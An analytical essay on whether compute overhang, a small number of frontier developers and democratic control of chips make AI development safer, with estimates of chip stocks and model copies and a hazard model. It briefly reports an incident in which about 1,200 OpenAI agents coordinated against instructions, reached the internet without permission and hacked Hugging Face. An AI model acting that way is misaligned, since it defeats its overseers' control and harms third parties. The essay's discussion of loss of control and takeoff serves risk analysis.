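# Do compute overhang, the number of AI developers and control of chip supply make AI development safer?

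## The claim that the present AI landscape is relatively safe

Some writers on AI policy hold that the world is in a fairly good position to develop very capable artificial intelligence now, and would be in a worse one after a delay. They point out that there is little idle computing power for a better AI system to use, that only a few organisations can build the most capable models, and that democratic countries control the supply of the specialised chips these models need. If these conditions would weaken with time or during a deliberate halt, then waiting would add risk, even though it would also give people more time to prepare.

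### How computing power becomes capability

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model does its tasks well. OpenAI (2023), the company behind ChatGPT, divides training into two stages in a slide deck on the US Department of Energy's website. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of data to predict, reason and solve problems. In post-training, developers use human feedback and targeted tests to bring the model's behaviour closer to what people want. Inference means running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to work through a long task.

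Both activities consume compute, which is the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. In *Abundant Intelligence* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, distinguished inference compute, which runs the models, from training compute, which keeps making them better. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between the two and leave some for the experiments its researchers use to decide what to train next.

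AI capability depends on algorithms as well as chips, because better model designs and training methods get more capability from the same chips. Researchers account for both with "effective compute", which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If, in one year, a developer doubles its chips and its researchers find methods that need only a third of the processing for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold.

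Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) describes a debate among people worried about AI over whether to pause its development. Alexander wrote that a short ban on training bigger models might slightly slow the search for better algorithms but would not slow hardware at all, and that companies would rush to use everything that had built up when the ban ended. Such a reserve is called compute overhang. It is computing power that exists, or that developers could soon buy, but that nobody yet uses for the most capable AI. Writers define the term in conflicting ways, but they share the worry that capability could jump once someone uses the reserve.

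Timelines are estimates of how long it will take to reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. A takeoff can be slow or fast, depending on how many months or years it lasts, and continuous or discontinuous, depending on whether capability increases in small steps or large jumps. Short timelines can be combined with a slow takeoff, in which case takeoff begins soon but lasts a long time.

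### What would count as a catastrophe

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. The argument about compute overhang, the number of developers and control of chip supply concerns a narrower set of outcomes that could be sudden and very hard to reverse.

The best-known risk is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends their developers never intended and people can no longer stop or correct them. People could also misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A government or company could use a large lead in AI to seize power at home or abroad. Countries could also go to war over AI. Nora Belrose, a participant in the debate that Astral Codex Ten covered, feared that countries that had paused AI development would be tempted to attack those that had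 not, before they fell too far behind.

Lowering one of these risks can raise another. A single developer far ahead of everyone else could be careful without losing its lead, but it could also use that lead to take power.

### Altman's statement and its reconstruction

The claim goes back to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman published for OpenAI in February 2023. He described a two-by-two table in which AGI arrives soon or late and takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the "safest quadrant". He reasoned that coordination between developers seemed easier if AGI came soon, and that an early arrival would leave less of a compute overhang, making a slow takeoff more likely. A slow takeoff would then give people more time to work out by experiment how to make AI safe, and to adapt to it.

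In a footnote to the statement, OpenAI said that creating AGI seemed to require huge amounts of compute. It counted this among the "gifts" of the situation because the world would know who was working on AGI.

In the same text, Altman wrote that it might at some point be important for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased the compute behind new models. He also expected that coordinating to slow down "at critical junctures" would be important.

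In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz (2023) tried to spell out Altman's one-sentence argument in a form he would recognise as his own. Neither of them worked at OpenAI, and neither fully accepted the conclusion. They conceded that if a slow takeoff were equally likely whether AGI came early or late, long timelines would be better, since people would get the slow takeoff and extra years before it. The case therefore depends on a slow takeoff being *more likely* if AGI comes early. Their argument has four steps.

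They first argued that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one because society has time to respond and capabilities do not suddenly exceed what existing safeguards can handle. Developers can also use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, for example by using GPT-5 to align GPT-6 (get it to pursue what people intend). They granted that a slow takeoff probably brings in more developers and spreads powerful models more widely, but thought short timelines would partly offset this by keeping the existing Western companies in the lead.

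Next came the link between short timelines and a slow takeoff, and this is where the features of the 2023 landscape enter. Hadshar and Lintz gave several reasons why coordination looked easier then than it would later:

- Only a handful of labs were at the frontier. The number could grow as commercial incentives strengthened, as entry became easier, as laggards caught up, or as staff left to found rivals.
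- All of those labs were Western, so an agreement among them did not have to bridge the divide between China and the West.
- Most of them acknowledged the risks of AI and supported safety work, and might be more cautious than whoever came after them.
- Frontier AI needed so much compute that it was obvious who was building it.

They called it "plausible" that the overhang was lower in 2023 than it would be later. It could grow through an advance in computing technology, a sudden inflow of capital, or regulation, since a moratorium on large training runs would leave chips available for later runs. They qualified their claims in footnotes, saying that future labs might be more cautious if understanding of the risks spread, and that a more intense race might prove their expectation about overhang wrong.

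The third step weighed time gained before takeoff against time lost during it. Suppose a delay adds *a* months before takeoff and shortens takeoff by *b* months. If a month is worth *v* to AI safety work before takeoff and *w* during it, the delay does net harm when *b* × *w* is greater than *a* × *v*. Hadshar and Lintz gave no numbers, but they argued that *w* is higher than *v* because during takeoff researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, governments can regulate something they have seen, and ordinary people can learn to use AI and to defend themselves against it. One commenter guessed that a pause would gain six months and lose three, in which case it does harm if a month during takeoff is worth more than twice a month before it. Another commenter put that ratio at ten for alignment research, though nobody had measured either figure.

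The last step in the argument was the claim that a safe way through exists. If there isn't one, an early and slow takeoff could be the best option available and still be terribly dangerous. Hadshar and Lintz said they understood this part least. The hope was that leading developers would slow down together once a test revealed a dangerous capability, and that AI assistants could do much of the alignment research.

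An early commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology, but said that a company can bring the date of AGI somewhat closer. This is a fair description of the practical stakes. Developers and governments face a choice about when AGI arrives, and the argument is a prediction about how that timing affects takeoff speed.

### How control of chips entered the argument

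Neither of these 2023 texts lists democratic control of the chip supply as a separate advantage. Both make the point that a project needing an enormous data centre is hard to hide. Control is stronger than this visibility because it is the power to withhold the chips.

That power comes from the industry's dependence on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips. TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Astral Codex Ten reported broad agreement among participants in the 2023 pause debate that governments would enforce a pause on other countries by refusing to export chips to them.

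Control of the chip supply can be a reason to continue AI development while that control lasts, but people who want to restrain AI also see it as a way to slow or stop development. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* counts frontier AI's dependence on "a very specific supply chain" as a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to hold capabilities back. *We need a hardware moratorium now* goes much further and proposes a full halt to making and selling new AI chips for training clusters, arguing that hardware is the only physical choke point available.

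### The argument in numbered steps

With chip control added, the argument runs as follows.

1. At present little compute lies unused, few developers are at the frontier and they are fairly cautious, and democracies control the supply of advanced chips.
2. Each of these features lowers the risk of catastrophe. With a small overhang, a sudden jump in capability is less likely. With few developers, agreement on precautions is easier. With control of chips, democracies can see who is building frontier AI and can hold back those who would build it recklessly or use it for conquest.
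3. Each feature will weaken, either because time passes or because a pause weakens it.
4. Therefore a delay has a hidden cost: the most dangerous stage of AI development would take place with less of this protection.

Premise 3 contains two predictions, one about the effect of time and one about the effect of a pause, and they need different evidence. New companies may reach the frontier and China may learn to make better chips whether or not anyone pauses. A pause could also let unused chips pile up, or let developers outside the pause catch up with those inside it. A feature of the present landscape might last despite one of these effects but not the other.

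Over time, one protection might also weaken while another strengthens. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a world in which AI does not take over AI research until 2045. China and the United States are then about equally likely to be ahead, so a democratic lead cannot be counted on. But takeoff in that world is probably slower than if AI had taken over research earlier, the opposite of what one would expect from Altman's sentence.

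The conclusion is also weaker than "do not pause", because a delay can have a downside and still be worthwhile. Making a case against delay from step 4 requires the further premise that the downside outweighs whatever people would gain from the extra time. Hadshar and Lintz meant their trade of months to support that premise.

Calling the three features "stabilising" could mean either that they lower the risk of AI development or that they will themselves last. Premise 2 is that they lower risk, and premise 3 is that they will not last. The argument needs both premises. If advanced chips were going to stay in democratic hands for fifty years whatever anyone did, a ten-year delay would do no harm in that respect. And if a feature did nothing for safety, its loss would be no reason to hurry.

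### What has changed since 2023

The remark that all frontier labs are Western needs qualifying. By the measure of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, but Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps of four to 14 months. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It had slipped to ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). An agreement among Western companies alone would now leave out competitors months behind the frontier.

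Altman's position has also changed. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) contrasts the 2023 argument about overhang with his later plans to expand the global chip supply. In September 2026, he publicly agreed with a call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, to slow the growth of AI capabilities, as Singh reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026).

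Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Hadshar and Lintz similarly held that time spent alongside powerful systems is worth more than time before those systems exist. They had used this view to explain why one might give up time early on, while Amodei used it to explain why developers should now take more time.

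## What compute overhang is and how large it is now

The claim that a delay adds to compute overhang is hard to test because people use the term for at least four quantities. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short post from early 2023, reports several answers from friends who were asked what it meant. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argues that this definition is useless, since with good enough methods very little hardware would do. The four meanings below are more useful, but the quantities they describe differ greatly in size today, and some grow while others shrink.

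### Four meanings of the term

An early meaning of compute overhang, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized, concerns the hardware that already exists when human-level AI arrives. *Why we need friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a scenario in which computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. Once somebody finds them, there is so much cheap hardware to run them on that AIs could quickly outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes first and powerful AI stays rare for a while because it is so expensive to run. Hardware already in use counts towards this kind of overhang if its owners could divert it to the new AI. An overhang measured this way, by comparing the world's chips with what one human-level AI needs, can be called a *stock overhang*.

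AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, defines overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable, mainly by using more training compute, if they wanted to and were free to do so. Stein-Perlman suggested measuring it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If the largest training run so far used 10,000 chips and a lab could use a million for the next one within months, this *training overhang* is two orders of magnitude. A legal cap on training runs would make the overhang grow.

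*Efficiency overhang* is the gap between the first human-level AI design and the better designs that AI could then discover. A commenter on the "Taboo" post described it as the extra intelligence that the same compute would yield once AI had improved its own algorithms a few times. The LessWrong wiki entry *Computing Overhang* has a similar definition, in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

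Finally, training a model takes far more compute than running it, so the chips that trained it can run many copies. This can be called *copying overhang*. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10,000 chips, while running it took only about eight. Stein-Perlman replied on the AI Impacts blog that people now used "overhang" less often in this sense, but that the mismatch was worth noticing. After a single training run, anyone with the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) could run many copies of a model with a capability that nobody had before.

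### Why readers disagreed about Altman's sentence

Suppose a developer has trained its best model on 100,000 chips and could get a million within a few months. Its training overhang is a factor of ten. If it buys the chips and uses all of them for an equally long next run, the training overhang disappears.

The copying overhang has grown, though. A common rule of thumb is that a developer with ten times the training compute should make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times as much data, since 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly ten. Each copy then needs about 3.2 times as much compute to run, but the cluster has ten times as many chips, so it can run about three times as many copies.

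If the new model still falls short of human level, and the missing piece is an algorithm that takes another five years to find, the extra 900,000 chips and the factories that made them will add to the stock overhang when it is found. If the run does produce human-level AI, it will have done so before the world could build another five years' worth of chips, so the stock overhang will be smaller than it would have been later.

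Altman wrote that there would be less of an overhang if AGI came soon. That makes sense for stock overhang, because chips become cheaper and more numerous every year, but the reverse may be true of training overhang. The commenter on the "Taboo" post pointed out that a large overhang could already exist if timelines are very short, because AGI would then be within reach of a scale-up that developers could carry out but have not yet tried.

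Part of the disagreement is about whether a timeline is discovered or chosen. Learning that AGI is close is evidence that there is a dangerous amount of room to scale up, whereas scaling up to make AGI come sooner uses that room. Altman was probably thinking of timelines as a choice, since he was running a company that had to decide how fast to go.

The same commenter wondered whether Altman had meant efficiency overhang, and thought short timelines clearly imply less of it. A developer that reaches AGI early, with little compute, must have a fairly efficient design, which leaves less to improve. But the implication seems less clear than the commenter thought, because researchers would also use the extra years before a later AGI to improve algorithms, and the later design might be more efficient.

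### How many copies the training chips could run

*Counting AGIs* (2024) sets out the usual method for estimating the copying overhang. Dividing the training compute by the length of the training run in seconds gives the number of operations the cluster can perform each second. Dividing that by the operations needed to generate one token (a piece of text averaging three-quarters of a word) gives the tokens the cluster can generate each second. Dividing again by the tokens per second that one copy needs to work at human speed gives the number of copies the cluster could run.

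copies = training compute ÷ (seconds of training × operations per token × tokens per second per copy)

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated that the computers used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at once. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, and that each copy would produce ten tokens per second at 10¹² operations per token.

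The largest training run in Epoch AI's data with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The calculation for a model of that scale needs several more assumptions:

- **Length of the run.** *Counting AGIs* gives 100 days as a common duration.
- **Cost of a token.** xAI has not published Grok 4's size. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates 100 to 600 billion operations per token for OpenAI's GPT-5, which serves here as a stand-in.
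- **Lost efficiency.** Chips get less useful work done when running a model than when training one. Epoch AI assumed 5–30% of peak speed for running models, while Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15–35% for pre-training. Halving the training rate is a rough allowance for the difference.
- **Human speed.** Davidson's ten tokens per second is close to Epoch AI's figure for human thought, 380 words per minute.

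| Step | Assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute ÷ length of run | 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 100 days | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second |
| Allowance for lost efficiency | half the training rate | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second |
| ÷ cost of a token | 100–600 billion operations | 48–290 million tokens per second |
| ÷ speed of one copy | 10 tokens per second | 5–29 million copies |

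The number is so large because a training run processes trillions of tokens in a few months, while a person processes about ten a second. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from hardware speeds, using Llama 3 70B, a much smaller model from Meta. About 24,000 chips trained it, and each could generate some 2,000 tokens per second. At 40 tokens per second per copy, the chips could run 1.2 million copies.

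The weakest assumption is that a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI found that, on software tasks the evaluator METR had used to test GPT-5, the model typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 28 to 280 tokens for each second of human work. If the last row of the table used these figures, the cluster would do the work of between 170,000 and 10 million people, and only on tasks the model can do. Epoch AI's own estimate for the chips OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same compute by the estimated processing power of a human brain gives only about 100,000.

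Memory limits lower these numbers further. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's weights and a record of the task so far from its memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates this effect for Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, running on all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, with 128,000 tokens of input, which is realistic for long software tasks.

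A developer would also have to take the chips away from other work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI researchers running on a lab's chips would take compute away from the experiments that research depends on. If their ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers, it would make sense to run no copies at all. This is a good reason to doubt that a lab would give copies its whole cluster on the first day, but a small share could be enough to run many of them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute.

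### The world's stock of AI chips

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives a world total of 20.2 million for 31 March 2026.

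The stock roughly tripled in 2025. In October 2026, Juniewicz and You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the March total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 40 million by the end of 2026, though this extrapolation could easily be off by several million.

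Five frontier developers together used only an estimated 38% to 51% of the AI chips in operation in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, for a total of 6.1 million. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between its frontier lab and its other businesses.

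The rest of the world's AI chips serve smaller developers, people running open models, and systems that have little to do with chatbots, such as those that choose what appears in an Instagram feed. These chips are mostly in use, and there is hardly any overhang in the everyday sense of idle chips. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% in 2026 by May, and Epoch AI's proxies suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to generate them grows 3.4-fold.

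Frontier developers' share of the world's compute is probably rising. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in late 2026 Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total will have 40% after two and a half years.

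### How much larger the next training run could be

The training overhang depends on how much of a developer's compute already goes into its largest runs, and that share is small. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and the other half for research and development. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of their final training runs, which produce the released models. Final runs accounted for about 10% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and generating training data.

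If OpenAI's 10% also held in 2025, final training runs took only about a twentieth of all its compute. The company could therefore have trained a much larger model, but only by cutting off about a billion users and stopping its experiments. Its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, running for 100 days at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, would perform about 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations, nine times the number estimated for training Grok 4.

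Training is also much easier on chips in one place. The largest single site in Epoch AI's data for March 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run three to four times the size of Grok 4's by the same arithmetic. Developers have mostly stopped publishing the information needed to estimate training compute, so recent models may already have used more than Grok 4 did and closed part of this gap. Even if one developer could somehow have taken over and linked all 16 million chips in operation at the end of 2025, its largest possible run would have been only about 80 times the size of Grok 4's.

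Going further means building more, which takes longer at each scale. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates from 2025:

| Developer's investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
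| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Ten times that amount would be beyond the last row. Money is also becoming a limit, since the industry's spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

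Physical shortages also limit how much compute developers can get. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of fast memory and a packaging step that joins them, and a shortage of any one of these delays the finished chip. The chips then need electricity. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company internally forecast more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that frontier labs said they feared they had not secured enough energy, chips or data-centre leases. Developers that cannot currently get the compute they want do not have a large training overhang.

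AI developers had a compute overhang in 2022. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) points out that before ChatGPT, the chip industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily turn that capacity to AI. Developers have been drawing on that capacity ever since.

The remaining limits may be softer than the table suggests. xAI built its first giant data centre, Colossus, in 122 days, when one to two years would have been typical. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that longer lead times would soon slow the growth of compute, but any further slowdown since 2024 in its sales data up to autumn 2026 is too small to distinguish from chance. Still, growth of 2.5-fold a year is not a jump. The training overhang is about tenfold, which is small for a field where training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and a developer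 could use that overhang only by wrecking its own business.

### How large the stock and efficiency overhangs are

The stock overhang depends on how much computing power the first human-level AI will need to run, which nobody knows. If it needed no more than Kimi K2.6, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could run between 50 million and 2 billion copies at ten tokens per second, depending on the length of the input. Those chips made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time. If the AI had to generate a thousand times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, which *Counting AGIs* treats as a possibility, the copies on those chips could still do the work of between 50,000 and 2 million people.

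The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, according to an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw computing power. Raw computing power alone grew 2.6-fold. Chips can be scarce for training and serving customers even while the stock overhang is large and growing, because the owners of busy chips can switch them to a more valuable use.

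Efficiency overhang is the hardest to measure because it requires a comparison with algorithms that nobody has found. The human brain gives a very rough lower bound. *Counting AGIs* cites an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Over a person's first 20 years, that adds up to about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/800 of the compute that trained Grok 4. The comparison leaves out everything evolution built into the brain beforehand, and Carlsmith's estimate could be wrong by a wide margin. But if the comparison is even approximately right, AI could become hundreds of times more efficient at learning without new chips, and limits on memory, packaging or power would not prevent it.

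## Whether a smaller overhang lowers the risk

The argument that a small overhang makes AI safer has several steps, some much better supported than others. A developer that already uses most of the compute it can get cannot make its next model vastly larger than its last, so capability rises smoothly. A model that can do a little damage therefore appears before one that can do a lot, which gives researchers warning. They use the warning to study each generation and fix its faults before the next one arrives, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

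### From unused compute to useful safety work

Benchmark data give a rough idea of how big a jump unused compute could cause. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one method at several sizes, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). At that rate, ten times the compute would add about 0.39 units, or eight months of ordinary progress, and a thousand times the compute would add about two years of progress. Today's roughly tenfold training overhang could therefore produce an unpleasant surprise, but a much smaller one than a thousandfold overhang could.

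However, compute is only part of what drives progress, so a developer with every chip in use can still get a sudden gain from a better method. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. On the central estimate, a developer that never added a chip would still gain about 0.3 units a year. They also found that the best models began to improve nearly twice as fast from about April 2024, and they attribute some of the later gains to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

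Smooth progress gives warning only if people notice what is happening. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, their statistical test usually detected it within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without an acceleration. An acceleration that lasted only a few weeks would be over before such a test detected it. Outsiders also see only what companies release. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only Anthropic's public models in the data, one can still argue that a single model was a step up and the pace otherwise stayed the same, but the company's unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

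A warning helps more against some dangers than others. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) observe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that attack and defence in computer security are both largely digital, so AI could speed them up together. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Extra months therefore help more against a pandemic than against a cyberattack. They probably also help a good deal against loss of control, since recent AI systems have become harder to oversee and researchers may need longer to understand each one.

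### When speed itself adds risk

All this assumes that it is more dangerous to cover the same ground faster. A small model shows when that is true. Suppose AI capability rises at a speed of *v* units a year, and that two kinds of risk come with it. Step hazard comes from each advance to a more capable AI, for instance when a company deploys a model with a flaw that nobody has found. State hazard builds up with each month spent at a given level of capability, for instance because criminals can use a dangerous model the whole time. (The letters here have nothing to do with those in Hadshar and Lintz's trade of months.)

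Let the step hazard be *k* × *v*ᵃ per year and the state hazard *s* per year. Gaining one unit of capability takes 1/*v* years, so the total hazard of gaining it is:

(*k* × *v*ᵃ + *s*) ÷ *v* = *k* × *v*ᵃ⁻¹ + *s*/*v*

The exponent *a* determines whether going faster can increase the total risk. If *a* is 1, the first term is *k*, so each advance carries the same step hazard however soon it follows the last one. Going faster is then safer because it shortens the exposure to state hazard. If *a* is above 1, the step hazard of each advance grows with speed, and the total risk is lowest at an intermediate speed.

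The table uses invented values, *a* = 2, *k* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1, so only the pattern matters. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−total hazard).

| Speed (units a year) | Step hazard | State hazard | Total | Chance of catastrophe per unit gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 7 | 1.40 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 76% |

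The same formula shows why a jump can be more dangerous than steady progress. If AI gains one unit of capability over a year at a steady pace, the total hazard is 0.3 and the chance of catastrophe is 26%. If progress instead stalls for ten months and the whole unit arrives in the last two, the speed in those two months is 6, the step hazard is 1.2, and the chance of catastrophe is 73%, although AI ends the year at the same level. With *a* = 1, both paths would carry the same 26% chance. In this model, then, a jump from a compute overhang adds risk only if *a* is above 1.

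Nobody has measured *a*, but I expect it to be above 1 where safety work takes a certain amount of time however much anyone spends, as with watching a model over months of real use, passing a law or vaccinating a country. I expect it to be close to 1 where each model needs a fixed amount of work and adding people gets that work done faster.

### Objections to using up the overhang

Using up an overhang means building dangerous AI sooner, with less time to prepare for it. One argument for doing so anyway is that *k* and *s* vary by stage. A jump between two weak models does little harm, so it is better to spend spare compute there than to leave it for a jump from human level to something far beyond. This argument was stronger a few years ago, because jumps between models at the current level can now do significant harm. Chan and colleagues recount that in 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which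 were supposed to work separately on security tests, coordinated with each other, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone, reject the argument altogether. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that intelligence may need very little hardware. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about 100 watts, so AI has a lot of room to become more efficient. An AI that took up a large part of the world's compute might be clever enough to find new algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards there could be a thousand smarter-than-human AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people, even if every chip had been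 in use beforehand.

Scarce chips would still make some difference. The first such AI would be expensive to run, there would be few copies of it, and it would have to test its ideas on chips its owner also wanted for other work. If finding better algorithms takes many large experiments, scarcity could make a jump in capability take months instead of days. If it takes mostly thought, scarcity would hardly slow it, and the owner would soon clear other work off the chips anyway. The objection is strong against the idea that a small training overhang is enough for safety, but its strength depends on how much compute AI research needs.

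Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that gradual change can be too fast. Intelligence rose from chimpanzee level to human level without a sudden jump, yet other animals had no time to adapt. The formula is consistent with this, since its step hazard depends on *v*, which can be very high even on a smooth path.

Yudkowsky and Soares's remaining objection is that developers grow AIs through training rather than designing them piece by piece, and nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers want. They see no reason why growing more AIs as early as possible would solve this. Altman's side argues that researchers need capable models to experiment on. Faster progress gives researchers more models to study but less time with each, so it helps only if they are short of models rather than time. Soares has argued that alignment needs serial effort, meaning steps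 that must be done one after another. If so, *a* is well above 1, which counts equally against jumps from an overhang and against racing to use one up.

### The dispute over Altman's chip plans

In early 2024, Altman was reportedly trying to raise an enormous sum for new chip factories, most often given as $7 trillion. Critics objected that someone who wants AGI to come early, while chips are scarce, should not be trying to make chips plentiful. Yudkowsky and Soares said his chip plans showed that the 2023 argument for building AGI early was an excuse.

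Defenders of the plan replied that chips are not an overhang if developers use them as soon as they leave the factory. They argued that developers would then scale up steadily, see how each larger model behaved and correct their mistakes. Some added that chips designed for today's models might be bad at running a very different algorithm, which would limit any AI that discovered one.

The critics answered with two thought experiments. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, takeoff would last a day, so speeding everything up does not make takeoff slow. If everyone on Earth slept for twenty years and then resumed their work, takeoff would be exactly as fast as before, so delay does not in itself make it fast. To get a slow takeoff, one would have to speed up everything *except* the main obstacle to AGI, so that this obstacle was overcome gradually. In Altman's 2023 argument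 the obstacle was compute, so anyone who wanted a slow takeoff should above all avoid building chips faster.

The critics seem right about the stock overhang. Putting new chips to work at once keeps the training overhang small, but it also means that more chips exist when human-level AI arrives, unless the extra chips bring that date forward enough to cancel the effect. Specialised chips offer little protection, because chip factories can switch to whatever sells, and extra supply makes other kinds of chips cheaper too. However, Altman's inconsistency is mainly evidence about him, and the original argument could be sound even if its best-known advocate did not act on it.

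### Whether software alone could cause a jump

If AI can speed up AI research on existing chips, capability could rise sharply even if no compute is sitting unused. Chan and colleagues call this a software-driven intelligence explosion. Using a calculation like the one for copying overhang, they estimate that once models match human experts at today's running costs, OpenAI's chips for running models could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of about ten. The size of this workforce depends on how many chips a developer has, whether or not they were idle before.

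More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with an equation that economists use for innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

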